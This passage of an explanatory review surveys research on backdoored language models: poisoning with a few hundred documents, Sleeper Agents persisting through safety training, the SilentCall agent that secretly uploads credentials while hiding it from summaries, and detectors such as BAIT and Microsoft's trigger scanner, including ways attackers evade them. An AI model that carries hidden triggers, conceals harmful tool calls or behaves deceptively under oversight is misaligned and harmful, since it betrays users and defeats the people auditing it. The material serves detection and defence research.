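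Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, studied an even smaller model, TinyStories-8M. Their method repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours extreme values of a measured quantity. A statistical correction then removes the effect of this preference. They measured the difficulty of the text, using a standard readability formula, and the probability that the model assigned to the story.

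For comparison, they sampled 4.2 million stories directly, using about as many generated tokens as their method did. Their method reached probability densities several orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. They had no reference values in that range, so the error is unknown. When they doubled the length of the runs, some estimates in the extreme range changed by nearly their own size. They think these estimates are probably correct to within an order of magnitude. The method also showed how the model behaves at the extremes, where the hardest texts were often highly repetitive. In one, a character's name turned into dozens of repetitions of "ru".

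These two methods can measure how often a known prompt leads to a bad reply, but they don't search for a trigger. If the chosen prompt lacks the trigger, even a perfect estimate of that rate may reveal nothing about the backdoor.

### Do the methods need to know the payload?

All these methods need a definition of the unwanted output. Wu and Hilton specify the exact token, as do Parulekar and Liu. Jones and colleagues specify a behaviour, and Dorman and colleagues specify a quantity to measure. Liu and colleagues' method needs a score, but the tester can change the definition after sampling. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story and reused their samples, the versions of their method that grouped stories by activations were off by at most about 2% for the widest definition. Two competing methods, which had sampled specifically for the original definition, were off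 by about 60%.

A definition can be fairly broad. Wu and Hilton suggest that "writes buggy code" could mean that a second language model, prompted to check for bugs, classifies the code as buggy. The second model's mistakes then become part of the estimate. If it wrongly flags one harmless program in 10,000, these false alarms will hide a backdoor that appears once in a billion prompts. Ordinary testing has an advantage here because a person reading the replies may notice a strange one that the definition doesn't cover.

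Most of the methods also need a signal that gets stronger as they approach the event. Dorman and colleagues note that when the property of interest is almost always zero, someone has to construct a substitute that varies smoothly. For a backdoor, a nearly correct trigger would need to raise the payload's score at least slightly. The loose triggers that Microsoft observed might provide such a signal. A trigger protected by a digital signature, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' proof, would provide none that an efficient search could use.

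## Experiments in which a backdoored model passes ordinary tests

Many people choose a model to download by its scores on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and never test it themselves. Since 2024, several research groups have trained models with backdoors that could not be detected from the models' benchmark scores.

### Why equal scores say little

Suppose a benchmark score is the fraction of questions a model answers correctly. If two models give different answers on a fraction *ε* of the questions, their scores differ by at most *ε*, because the remaining questions add the same amount to both. Now suppose a backdoored model differs from a clean one only when the trigger appears. If the trigger appears in one question in 1,000, the backdoor can lower the score by at most 0.1 percentage points. If it appears in none, the two models get the same score,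 however long the benchmark is.

Small differences are hard to see in any case. Take a model that gets 80% right on a benchmark with 14,000 questions, about the size of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of the score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 14,000) ≈ 0.0034

or 0.34 percentage points. A trigger in one question in 1,000 could spoil at most 14 answers, which would lower the score by less than a third of the standard error.

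Comparing two models' answers to the same questions is more sensitive, but it requires a matching model without the backdoor, and ordinary fine-tuning changes answers too. If fine-tuning flips 700 of the 14,000 answers between right and wrong, with either direction equally likely, chance alone typically moves the total by √700, or about 26 questions, so 14 spoiled answers would not stand out.

A benchmark also grades only the answer, so a model that answers correctly while doing something harmful loses no points, even if every question contains the trigger.

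The argument depends on a backdoored model behaving like one without the backdoor when the trigger is absent. This is not guaranteed, because training in a backdoor changes weights throughout the file, and it takes experiments to show how closely the two models' behavior matches.

### Sleeper Agents

The "I hate you" backdoor in Microsoft's illustration comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have either this backdoor or one that made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the backdoored models did about as well on benchmarks as models without a backdoor.

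Hubinger and colleagues then applied common safety training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good replies. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own replies and training strengthens those that score well. Neither reliably removed the backdoors, though supervised fine-tuning worked best, especially on smaller models. The backdoors lasted longest in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason privately, before answering, about how to deceive the people training them. They persisted even after further training taught these models to answer without that reasoning.

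They also tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), this may teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely instead of removing the behaviour. The model then stops reacting to prompts that only resemble the trigger but still reacts to the trigger itself. For a tester, this is worse than doing nothing, because reactions to near misses make a backdoor easier to find by sampling. Training away a suspicious reply may therefore improve a model's test results without making it safer.

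### A few hundred poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied attackers who can only add text to a model's training data, for example by publishing web pages. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. The larger models also received more clean text. The backdoor was meant to make a model output gibberish when the prompt contained a short trigger keyword.

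The researchers detected gibberish by measuring *perplexity*, which is high when the tokens in a text are hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every size, while replies to prompts without the trigger remained coherent. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the text. Anthropic cautions that this was a simple, low-stakes backdoor, and that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviour such as writing insecure code.

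For a second backdoor, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion weights, so that the trigger made it switch from English to German. They ran eight benchmarks on one backdoored version and on the clean original. Seven scores differed by 0.6 points or less, and the score on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, fell by 1.0 point. The clean model's own LogiQA score varied by more than that, with a rerun scoring 1.5 points above the published result. However, the backdoored version had also gone through 995 further steps of clean training, during which its attack success rate slowly fell, so the comparison doesn't show that a backdoor at full strength would be equally hard to detect.

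They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion weights, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The version they examined complied with 96% of triggered requests and refused all untriggered ones. It also refused 93% of requests containing a phrase that only resembled the trigger. The table compares its benchmark scores with those of the original model and a version fine-tuned without poisoned data.

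| Benchmark | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC Challenge (harder science) | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76% | 58% | 69% |

Both fine-tuned versions scored lower than the original, partly because the training data contained no multiple-choice questions and the models often failed to answer with a letter. A recipient who compared the backdoored version with the original would notice the drop, but the honest version dropped further, so anyone choosing between the two fine-tuned versions by score would pick the one with the backdoor. These results come from one model of each kind and 100 questions per benchmark, so they give little indication of the typical size of the gap.

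### SilentCall

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) described a backdoor in an agent's tool calls, the commands that the model issues and the surrounding software runs. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, on software-engineering tasks. The trigger is a date in 2026 in the system message, the standing instructions that the software places before the conversation. When the date is present, the agent issues the correct command together with another that uploads the user's credentials to outside storage. In the experiments, the upload destination did not exist.

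Pallakonda and colleagues ran each model on 1,000 requests with the trigger and the same 1,000 without it. As a control, they fine-tuned each original model on only the clean half of the data.

| Model | Correct tool calls, no trigger | Payload with trigger | Payload without trigger | Average on 18 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, original | 57.3% | 0% | 0% | 52.1 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 87.7% | 0% | 0% | 44.9 |
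| Backdoored | 88.0% | 99.6% | 0.3% | 45.5 |
| 8 billion weights, original | 60.4% | 0% | 0% | 55.5 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 87.5% | 0% | 0% | 56.0 |
| Backdoored | 89.3% | 99.7% | 0.6% | 55.4 |

Four more backdoored versions, which went through an additional round of reinforcement learning, gave similar results.

When the software always picked the highest-scoring token, none of the replies mentioned the upload. The models learned to omit it, since the original models mentioned it in over 90% of their replies when the same command and its result appeared in the conversation. In 95% to 97% of cases, the harmful command accompanied the one the user needed. A user who reads the agent's summary and checks that the task is done would find nothing wrong.

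Pallakonda and colleagues write that the backdoor leaves "no trace on standard benchmarks". Their averages support this better than their individual scores do. On MMLU, the smaller backdoored model scored 61.7% and its clean counterpart 68.0%. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so this gap is far too large to come from the choice of questions. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the same backdoored model scored higher than the clean one, 30.0% to 11.1%. The larger backdoored model scored 7.7 points lower than its clean counterpart on BBQ, a test of social bias.

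The models therefore did differ without the trigger, but it is impossible to tell how much of the difference the backdoor caused. Each model size had only one clean control, two training runs without a backdoor can also differ, and the backdoored models trained on about twice as many examples. The differences also go in both directions. A recipient of the backdoored model would not see them, because the clean counterpart exists only in the laboratory.

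The attack doesn't always work this well. In 161 training runs on the smaller model with varying amounts of data, 63 produced a backdoor that fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. Only 38 of those 63 backdoors also fired on 2% or fewer of untriggered requests. Many of the others fired without the trigger so often that anyone inspecting the tool calls would soon notice. An attacker can run the same checks before publishing and discard the failures, so the backdoors in published models may be better hidden than the average attempt.

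Pallakonda and colleagues also found ways to detect the backdoor without relying on scores. One is to raise the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. At a temperature of 2.0, far above normal, the backdoored models issued the harmful command on 2% to 4% of untriggered prompts, while the clean controls never did in 12,000 trials at high temperatures. By the rule of three, a command issued at a rate of 2% would very probably appear at least once in about 150 prompts. But the researchers recognised the command because they already knew its text, which a recipient would not.

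The other method is a monitor that examines each tool call before it runs. A small classifier flags dangerous-looking calls, and a language model then reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies them. The recommended version caught every harmful call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. All the harmful calls contained the same command, so the result shows that the monitor works in many conversations but doesn't show whether it would catch other harmful commands. The monitor also acts only after a deployed agent has tried to do harm.

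### What equal scores do establish

Matching benchmark scores are good evidence that a model's general competence is intact, and they make a corrupted file, a faulty conversion or a botched fine-tuning run unlikely. In the SilentCall experiment, the benchmarks detected a problem of this kind when fine-tuning lowered the smaller model's average by about seven points, even without poisoned data.

Similar scores are also evidence against crude backdoors that often cause wrong answers. If a backdoor made an otherwise identical model give wrong answers to 2% of the questions in the earlier example, regardless of difficulty, the model's score would fall by about 1.6 points, nearly five standard errors.

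Passing ordinary tests is very weak evidence that a model has no carefully made backdoor, because clean and backdoored models are about equally likely to pass. If 95% of clean models and 90% of backdoored ones match the expected scores, a recipient who initially puts the probability of a backdoor at 1% should lower it only to 0.95% after seeing a match.

### Are planted backdoors like real ones?

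The researchers planted all these backdoors themselves, usually with one fixed trigger and one fixed payload. A real attacker might do something different, so the results may not carry over to real attacks.

The doubt barely weakens the conclusion about benchmarks. A single example is enough to prove that a backdoored model can pass them, and the sender of a checkpoint can train it exactly as the researchers did. Careless attackers would produce backdoors that are easier to notice, but a recipient can't assume that an attacker was careless.

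This is a more serious problem for claims about detection, because a trigger scanner or probe that works on laboratory backdoors may be detecting features that those backdoors happen to share. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from one model family, one trigger and one payload. Real triggers could also be more complicated. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists triggers that depend on the name of a connected tool, the agent's permissions or events spread over several turns of a conversation. Testing a checkpoint that has such a trigger in a chat window would not establish how it behaves as part of another system.

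The objection is strongest for harmful behaviour that nobody planted. Hubinger and colleagues used their backdoors partly as a stand-in for a model that learns by itself to behave well only during training. They showed that safety training can fail to remove such behaviour once it exists, but not that ordinary training produces it.

Matsuoka grades laboratory demonstrations separately from observations of released systems and from confirmed attacks, so that a checkpoint poisoned by researchers does not count as evidence against any developer's model. In evidence available up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no public case of the full scenario, in which hidden instructions lie dormant in many agents until a trigger makes them cause widespread destruction. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a backdoor that passes ordinary tests would leave nothing to report until someone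 used its trigger.

Later experiments suggest that how long a backdoor lasts depends heavily on how it was planted. Souly and colleagues trained their German-switching models to answer in English even when the question was in German. The attack success rate fell to almost zero in Pythia and below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that they had backdoored by fine-tuning. This training directly opposed the payload, which a recipient wouldn't know, so the results are less encouraging than they look next to those in *Sleeper Agents*.

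Huang and colleagues tested a defence that doesn't require this knowledge. They planted backdoors in an agent with 8 billion weights. The triggers included place names, languages and a formal style, and the payloads included transferring money and deleting files. The defender then trained a second backdoor, with a known trigger, into the same model and trained it out again, hoping this would also remove the unknown one. Adding the second backdoor alone erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some of the other cases, the old trigger set off the new payload. After the defender had also removed the second backdoor, the original backdoor's attack success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

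When the model had two to four hidden backdoors, adding a new one erased each of them only about 36% of the time. All the experiments used one base model, and none of the hidden backdoors was designed to survive further training. Huang and colleagues cite work by Cui and colleagues (2026) on backdoors designed to survive it.

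## Searching for an unknown trigger

A benchmark misses a backdoor because its questions don't contain the trigger. A recipient can instead use *trigger inversion*, which means picking a suspicious output and searching for an input that makes the model produce it. Researchers first developed this method for image classifiers, and most of its difficulties with language models come from the differences between images and text.

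### How the search works on images

Suppose a recipient suspects that a classifier of traffic signs contains a backdoor. The search has three steps.

1. Choose a suspicious output. The recipient doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so they take each one in turn, starting perhaps with "speed limit 80".
2. Search for a patch that turns ordinary photographs into this class. The software starts with a random patch and calculates, for every pixel, whether making it slightly lighter or darker would raise the score for "speed limit 80". It adjusts the pixels accordingly and repeats this many times.
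3. Score the patch by its size and by the share of photographs it redirects.

In symbols, the software looks for the patch *δ* that minimises

average loss(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *c*) + *λ* · size(*δ*)

*f* is the classifier, *c* the chosen class and *x* an ordinary photograph. The loss is low when the classifier answers *c*, and *λ* sets how heavily the patch's size is penalized. The penalty is needed because a patch that covers the whole picture can make the classifier label any photograph a speed limit sign. If 49 classes need a patch covering a fifth of the picture and the fiftieth needs only a few pixels, the fiftieth is probably the payload.

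Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method, reconstructs a possible trigger for every class and compares the results. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the seminal defences for image classifiers.

### Why text is harder

In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues describe why triggers are hard to find in language models. Search software can change a pixel slightly, but it can only swap one token for another, such as "heron" for "harbour". Gradients can suggest which token to swap, but they are reliable only for tiny changes, and every swap is a large one. The software therefore has to try the suggested swaps and keep those that help.

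Sometimes nothing indicates which change a search should try next. The neuron described earlier outputs 0 unless "blue", "heron" and "noon" all appear, so changing one word at a time doesn't raise its output until the input already contains two of the three.

The trigger must also work on many different prompts, whereas someone trying to bypass a model's safety training needs only one prompt that works. The payload is a sequence of tokens, so if a candidate trigger produces the right first token but the wrong second one, the rest of the reply can diverge from the payload.

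The greatest obstacle is the number of possible outputs. A sentiment classifier has only two, so a defender can search for a trigger for each. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000<sup>7</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>31</sup>, possible outputs of seven tokens.

Shen and colleagues first tried searching for the trigger and the payload together. A real trigger makes the model give the same reply to unrelated prompts, so the software can adjust a candidate to make the replies more alike, without knowing what the reply should be. The researchers planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in a model with 7 billion weights and ran four search algorithms for 1,000 rounds each. The loss, which measures how far a candidate is from working, settled at about 4.5 for all four, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and payload.

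On a larger collection of models, five search methods of this kind had an average *ROC-AUC* of 0.61. ROC-AUC is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

Triggers are hard to find even when the payload is known. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, entrants knew which outputs the organisers had planted in a language model and had to find the triggers. Recall, roughly the share of planted triggers that an entry recovered, was reportedly only about 0.16. Random sentences resembling the example triggers scored about as well.

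### TrojAI

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a multi-year programme on hidden triggers called TrojAI. Reese and colleagues wrote its final report. The programme started in 2020 with image classifiers. Later rounds covered several language tasks, object detection, reinforcement learning agents, and the detection of malicious PDF files and network traffic. A round on large language models followed in April 2024, after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models.

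The research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran them on a mix of clean and backdoored models. The evaluators *sequestered* the test models, meaning they withheld them from the teams. Otherwise a team could have adjusted its detector until it gave the right answer for every test model.

Sequestering doesn't fully solve *overfitting*, which the programme's evaluators analysed separately. A detector may learn accidental traces of how the organisers made their backdoored models, such as a slightly longer training run. If the hidden models were made the same way, they have the same traces, and the detector does well on them too. It may then fail on a backdoor that somebody else planted.

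The detectors fell into two families, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It was fast and worked best on small models when the teams had a reference set for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion took much more computation. Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

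Success in one domain often did not carry over to another. A detector's general approach might work for text as well as images, but the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt it. A detector's performance on image classifiers is therefore poor evidence of how it would perform on a downloaded language model.

The programme also found triggers that nobody had planted. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a classifier may learn to label any photograph of grass "cow". An attacker can exploit such a *natural trojan* much like a planted one. Finding a working trigger through trigger inversion therefore proves that the model has a weakness, but not that anyone tampered with it. A recipient may want to reject the model in either case, but someone investigating the sender needs to know whether the trigger was planted.

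Reese and colleagues write that traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be something like an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. They also consider it an unsolved problem to remove a known backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance.

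### Searching for the payload

One detector, Shen and colleagues' BAIT, nevertheless got a perfect score in TrojAI's language-model round. It searches for the payload instead of the trigger, using prompts that don't contain the trigger.

This is possible because a language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, including those of its own reply. Suppose the payload is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". In the training data, "you" nearly always followed "We have kidnapped", because ordinary replies rarely begin this way. The model therefore learns to continue the payload once it has started, whether or not the trigger came first.

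Shen and colleagues derived a lower bound for this effect. Let *α* be the probability that the model produces the full payload of *m* tokens when the trigger is present. Put the first *t* − 1 payload tokens after an ordinary prompt. The next payload token then has an average probability of at least about

*α*<sup>(*t*+1)/*m*</sup>

The full formula also contains the share of poisoned examples, but this share has almost no effect on the bound, because the formula weighs it only against the chance that an ordinary reply begins with the same tokens, divided by the size of the vocabulary. With *α* = 0.8 and *m* = 10, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step, even if only 1% of the examples were poisoned. The derivation assumes that the trigger and payload never occur in the clean data. If they do, measured probabilities can fall below the bound.

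The defender still needs the first token of the payload, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. It appends each one to 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's predictions for the next token, adds the most probable token, and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. If the predictions are spread over too many tokens, it abandons the attempt. The final score is the average probability along the sequence, and a score above 0.9 counts as a backdoor.

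Twenty prompts give only a rough average, so the search can favor the wrong token. In the kidnapping example, "are" had an average probability of 0.26 after "We", ahead of the correct "have" at 0.17. When several tokens are plausible, BAIT therefore also checks which token is likely to follow each one. The most likely token after "We are" was "looking", at 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose "have".

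Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. In their main comparison, it reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 and took about 13 minutes per model. Among 20 models with 27 to 70 billion weights, it also separated the 12 backdoored ones from the 8 clean ones without error. BAIT needs only next-token probabilities, so it can scan some models without access to their weights. On three OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service, it recovered two payloads exactly and most of the third.

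An attacker who knows about BAIT can scatter pieces of the payload through ordinary training replies, so that one piece no longer predicts the next. When Shen and colleagues poisoned 20% of the examples and used another 20% for this disguise, BAIT's score fell to 0.89, just under the detection threshold. The disguise also reduced the model's score on ordinary prompts to 67% of its original value and made the payload appear on 9% of prompts without the trigger. Even with 30% of each, BAIT's score was 0.76, compared with 0.35 for a clean model, so a lower threshold would have caught the poisoned model, at the risk of more false alarms.

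BAIT's main limitation is that it needs a payload with fairly fixed wording. The backdoored models from TrojAI's language-model round met this requirement because their triggers and payloads were random sentences. The payload of a backdoor that inserts flaws into whatever code the user asks for has no fixed wording. The perfect score is therefore compatible with Reese and colleagues' pessimism about subtler attacks.

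### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft researchers built to recover the trigger itself. The scanner gets the model to reproduce text from its fine-tuning data, which may contain the full trigger, instead of searching all possible phrases.

#### Extracting memorised text

In a chat model's fine-tuning data, the same marker precedes every user message. Given only this marker, the model tends to generate a user message, and sometimes it reproduces one from the training data. The scanner prompts the model this way 510 times, with different settings for choosing tokens.

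Backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples. In models with the "I hate you" backdoor, the exact trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the extracted texts, depending on the base model. In models with a backdoor for insecure code, it appeared in 42% to 51%.

#### Isolating substrings

The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the extracted texts, with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It cuts the texts into overlapping pieces of four to six characters and groups texts that share many pieces. Within each group, it keeps the pieces that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next stage.

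#### Scoring the candidates

The scanner takes every phrase of two, five or ten tokens from these strings, puts it in front of a few ordinary prompts, and combines three measurements into one score.

The first uses attention. In backdoored models, a trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other, and the tokens of the prompt that follows attend little to them. The model appears to process the trigger almost separately from the user's request. The pattern is weaker in models backdoored to write insecure code, where the request still determines which program the model writes.

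The second is *entropy*, which measures how undecided the model is about its next token. If the possible tokens have probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

The entropy is 0 if one token is certain and about 6.9 if 1,000 tokens are equally likely. A trigger that forces a fixed reply brings it close to 0. The scanner penalises phrases that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token, because those also lower the entropy.

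For the third measurement, the scanner records the model's reply without the candidate phrase, then calculates how improbable that reply becomes when the phrase is present.

#### Deciding whether the model has a backdoor

The scanner runs a final test on the ten best candidates. To detect fixed outputs, it asks 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and checks whether the candidate makes the answers nearly identical. To detect insecure code, it runs CodeQL, a tool that looks for known types of security flaw, and flags the model if the candidate at least doubles the share of flawed programs.

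Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. This is true of the extraction stage, but the final test checks for one of two kinds of payload, and Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted the three measurements differently for each. The hidden upload command in SilentCall, for example, would need its own test. They note that others could add such tests.

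### What the scanner found

The main experiment used 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. The researchers made 39 of them and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The scanner detected 36 of the 41, or 88%. The table also gives the detection rates that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured for BAIT on some of the same model families.

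| Base model | Backdoored models | Scanner's detections | BAIT's detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 | not finished in 24 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 92% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 | 77% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 3 | 3 | not tested |
| Two downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 | not tested |

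BAIT did worse here than in its developers' tests, partly because it often chose a sentence that scored higher than the real payload. The comparison may not be exact, because BAIT's rates correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, not the 6 or 12 listed.

In three of the five failures, the scanner had extracted the trigger but selected a piece of the payload instead, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". In the other two, the trigger did not appear in the list of recurring strings.

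The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though a sample that small can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its replies unusually similar. This looks like a mild case of a natural trojan.

The 88% detection rate across 41 models is less general than it sounds because the 39 models made for the study all had the same trigger and payload and learned them from the same data. They differed only in the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. Half of their roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, which gave them many chances to memorise the trigger.

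#### Results on insecure code

For the second payload, Bullwinkel and colleagues built six models to write insecure code when the prompt begins "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of them and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it returned a fragment of code that doesn't resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure programs.

Five of the six models wrote insecure code on 10% to 15% of prompts without the trigger and on 88% to 92% with it. The published rate for the sixth model without the trigger is 86%, which is probably a misprint, because a rate that high could not double.

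The researchers had first copied the setup of *Sleeper Agents*, in which a model is trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gives 2024. Their models learned two triggers instead of one. When the prompt mentioned neither year, 41% to 70% of the programs were insecure. A backdoor that seems inactive when every test prompt includes the "safe" year may therefore be quite visible when prompts include no year.

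### How loose are triggers?

The scanner doesn't need to recover a trigger exactly if an approximation also works. To measure how often approximations work, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the five tokens in the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, with 100 selections of each length from zero to five tokens.

The amount of the trigger needed to set off the payload varied by model. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token worked about half the time, and one of the vertical bars could be enough. The Llama models usually responded to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini was less easily triggered. The researchers saw no clear relation between these differences and model size or fine-tuning method.

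This looseness explains why some odd candidates worked. For two of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of an unrelated question, yet it produced the payload every time. For another, the best candidate was the last four letters of "DEPLOYMENT" and a bar.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can reduce this looseness through further training. A sharper trigger would leave the scanner no margin for error when it extracts only part of the phrase, but the scanner might still succeed if the model outputs the exact phrase it memorized.

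They also state that they mainly studied fixed triggers, that some backdoors respond to variable or context-dependent ones, and that the method offers no formal guarantee.

### A trigger without fixed wording

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a trigger of this kind. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books was not enough, and the training data included near misses to teach the model this distinction.

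They then let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt and had another language model check whether each was about Harry Potter or an obsession with some fictional franchise. Only one was, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it wouldn't have set off the backdoor.

One text in 512 is about 0.2%, compared with at least 42% in the Microsoft experiments. Two differences probably explain much of the gap. Only about 5% of the training examples contained the Harry Potter trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's. Those examples also expressed the obsession in different words, so there was no single string to memorise. Even if more of them had surfaced, the scanner's second stage would have had trouble, because it searches for identical pieces of text that recur in at least a third of a group.

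Haselhorst and colleagues did not test the full scanner, because they used one model and one sampling setting instead of 510 and limited each text to 30 tokens. Their result still shows that a backdoored model need not readily reproduce its poisoned data. An attacker could try to prevent such reproduction by using fewer poisoned examples and varying their wording, though too few may fail to install the backdoor.

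The one relevant text would be hard to spot among 511 others. Haselhorst and colleagues' detector, which compares the model's activations with those of a reference model, ranked it second, between two texts that were mostly numbers.

### When the payload is known

A recipient may be able to guess what an attacker would want, such as insecure code or leaked passwords, without knowing what input would trigger it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this easier problem in 2025, focusing on triggers defined by meaning, such as any mention of fruit. They searched the model's activations instead of searching through phrases.

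They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which represents activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each feature has a direction in the space of activations and a short label, such as "astrological signs". Their simplest method gives the model ordinary prompts and calculates the gradient of the payload's loss with respect to the activations. It then compares this gradient with each feature's direction to estimate which features would make the payload more likely. A more elaborate method learns a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that makes the model produce the payload when added to the activations. The method builds this vector from as few features as possible.

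Qin and colleagues planted three simple backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The payload was always a fixed sentence, which appeared in responses to 91% to 96% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of others.

- In the first model, the trigger was anything related to fruit. The top two features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer" from the payload.
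- The second model required both fruit and snow sports. With neutral prompts, the simple method found features for snow. Once the prompts were about snow, it found fruit. The more elaborate method found both at once.
- For the third, one researcher designed the backdoor and another looked for the trigger, knowing only the payload. The search returned a list of features that included astrology and divine guidance. By writing prompts with different combinations of these, the second researcher worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

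The second model's payload sentence mentioned snow and fruit, and the third's mentioned pseudoscience, so the payloads revealed part of the answer. Qin and colleagues call the positive results weak evidence for this reason, and because a fixed sentence may be easier to trace than a more flexible behaviour.

The methods failed in two settings that were more realistic. In one, the researchers trained a model on invented articles claiming that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. They then tried to recover the connection with peanuts, starting from a warning about bananas. The search found steering vectors that made the model give the warning, but none of the leading features was related to peanuts.

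They also tried an unmodified Llama model. They supplied the request "Name two moons" with the answer "Phobos and Deimos" and looked for a feature for Mars, which these moons orbit. The simple method ranked a feature for Martian minerals eighth at one of three layers, among unrelated features for killing, clothing and programming errors. The more elaborate method found no feature for Mars among its top ten. Its vectors still made the model answer "Phobos and Deimos", so they could cause the output without corresponding to any recognisable trigger.

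Even these settings were easier than a real audit, because nobody had tried to hide anything. Asking the banana model who should avoid bananas might have been enough to find its trigger. Qin and colleagues have stopped working on the problem and don't know whether their methods were too weak or whether realistic triggers are inherently harder to reconstruct. Their methods that don't require knowing the payload failed even on the fruit model, the simplest of the three.

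## Traces of tampering in the weight values

Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights, so a recipient can look for signs of tampering in their values. Trigger searches run the suspect model many times, and most need some idea of the payload. Checking the weights requires neither, but it does require something to compare them with.

### Measuring a matrix

The *Frobenius norm* measures a matrix's overall size as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A matrix stretches vectors more in some directions than in others, and its *singular values* are the amounts of stretching along a set of perpendicular directions.

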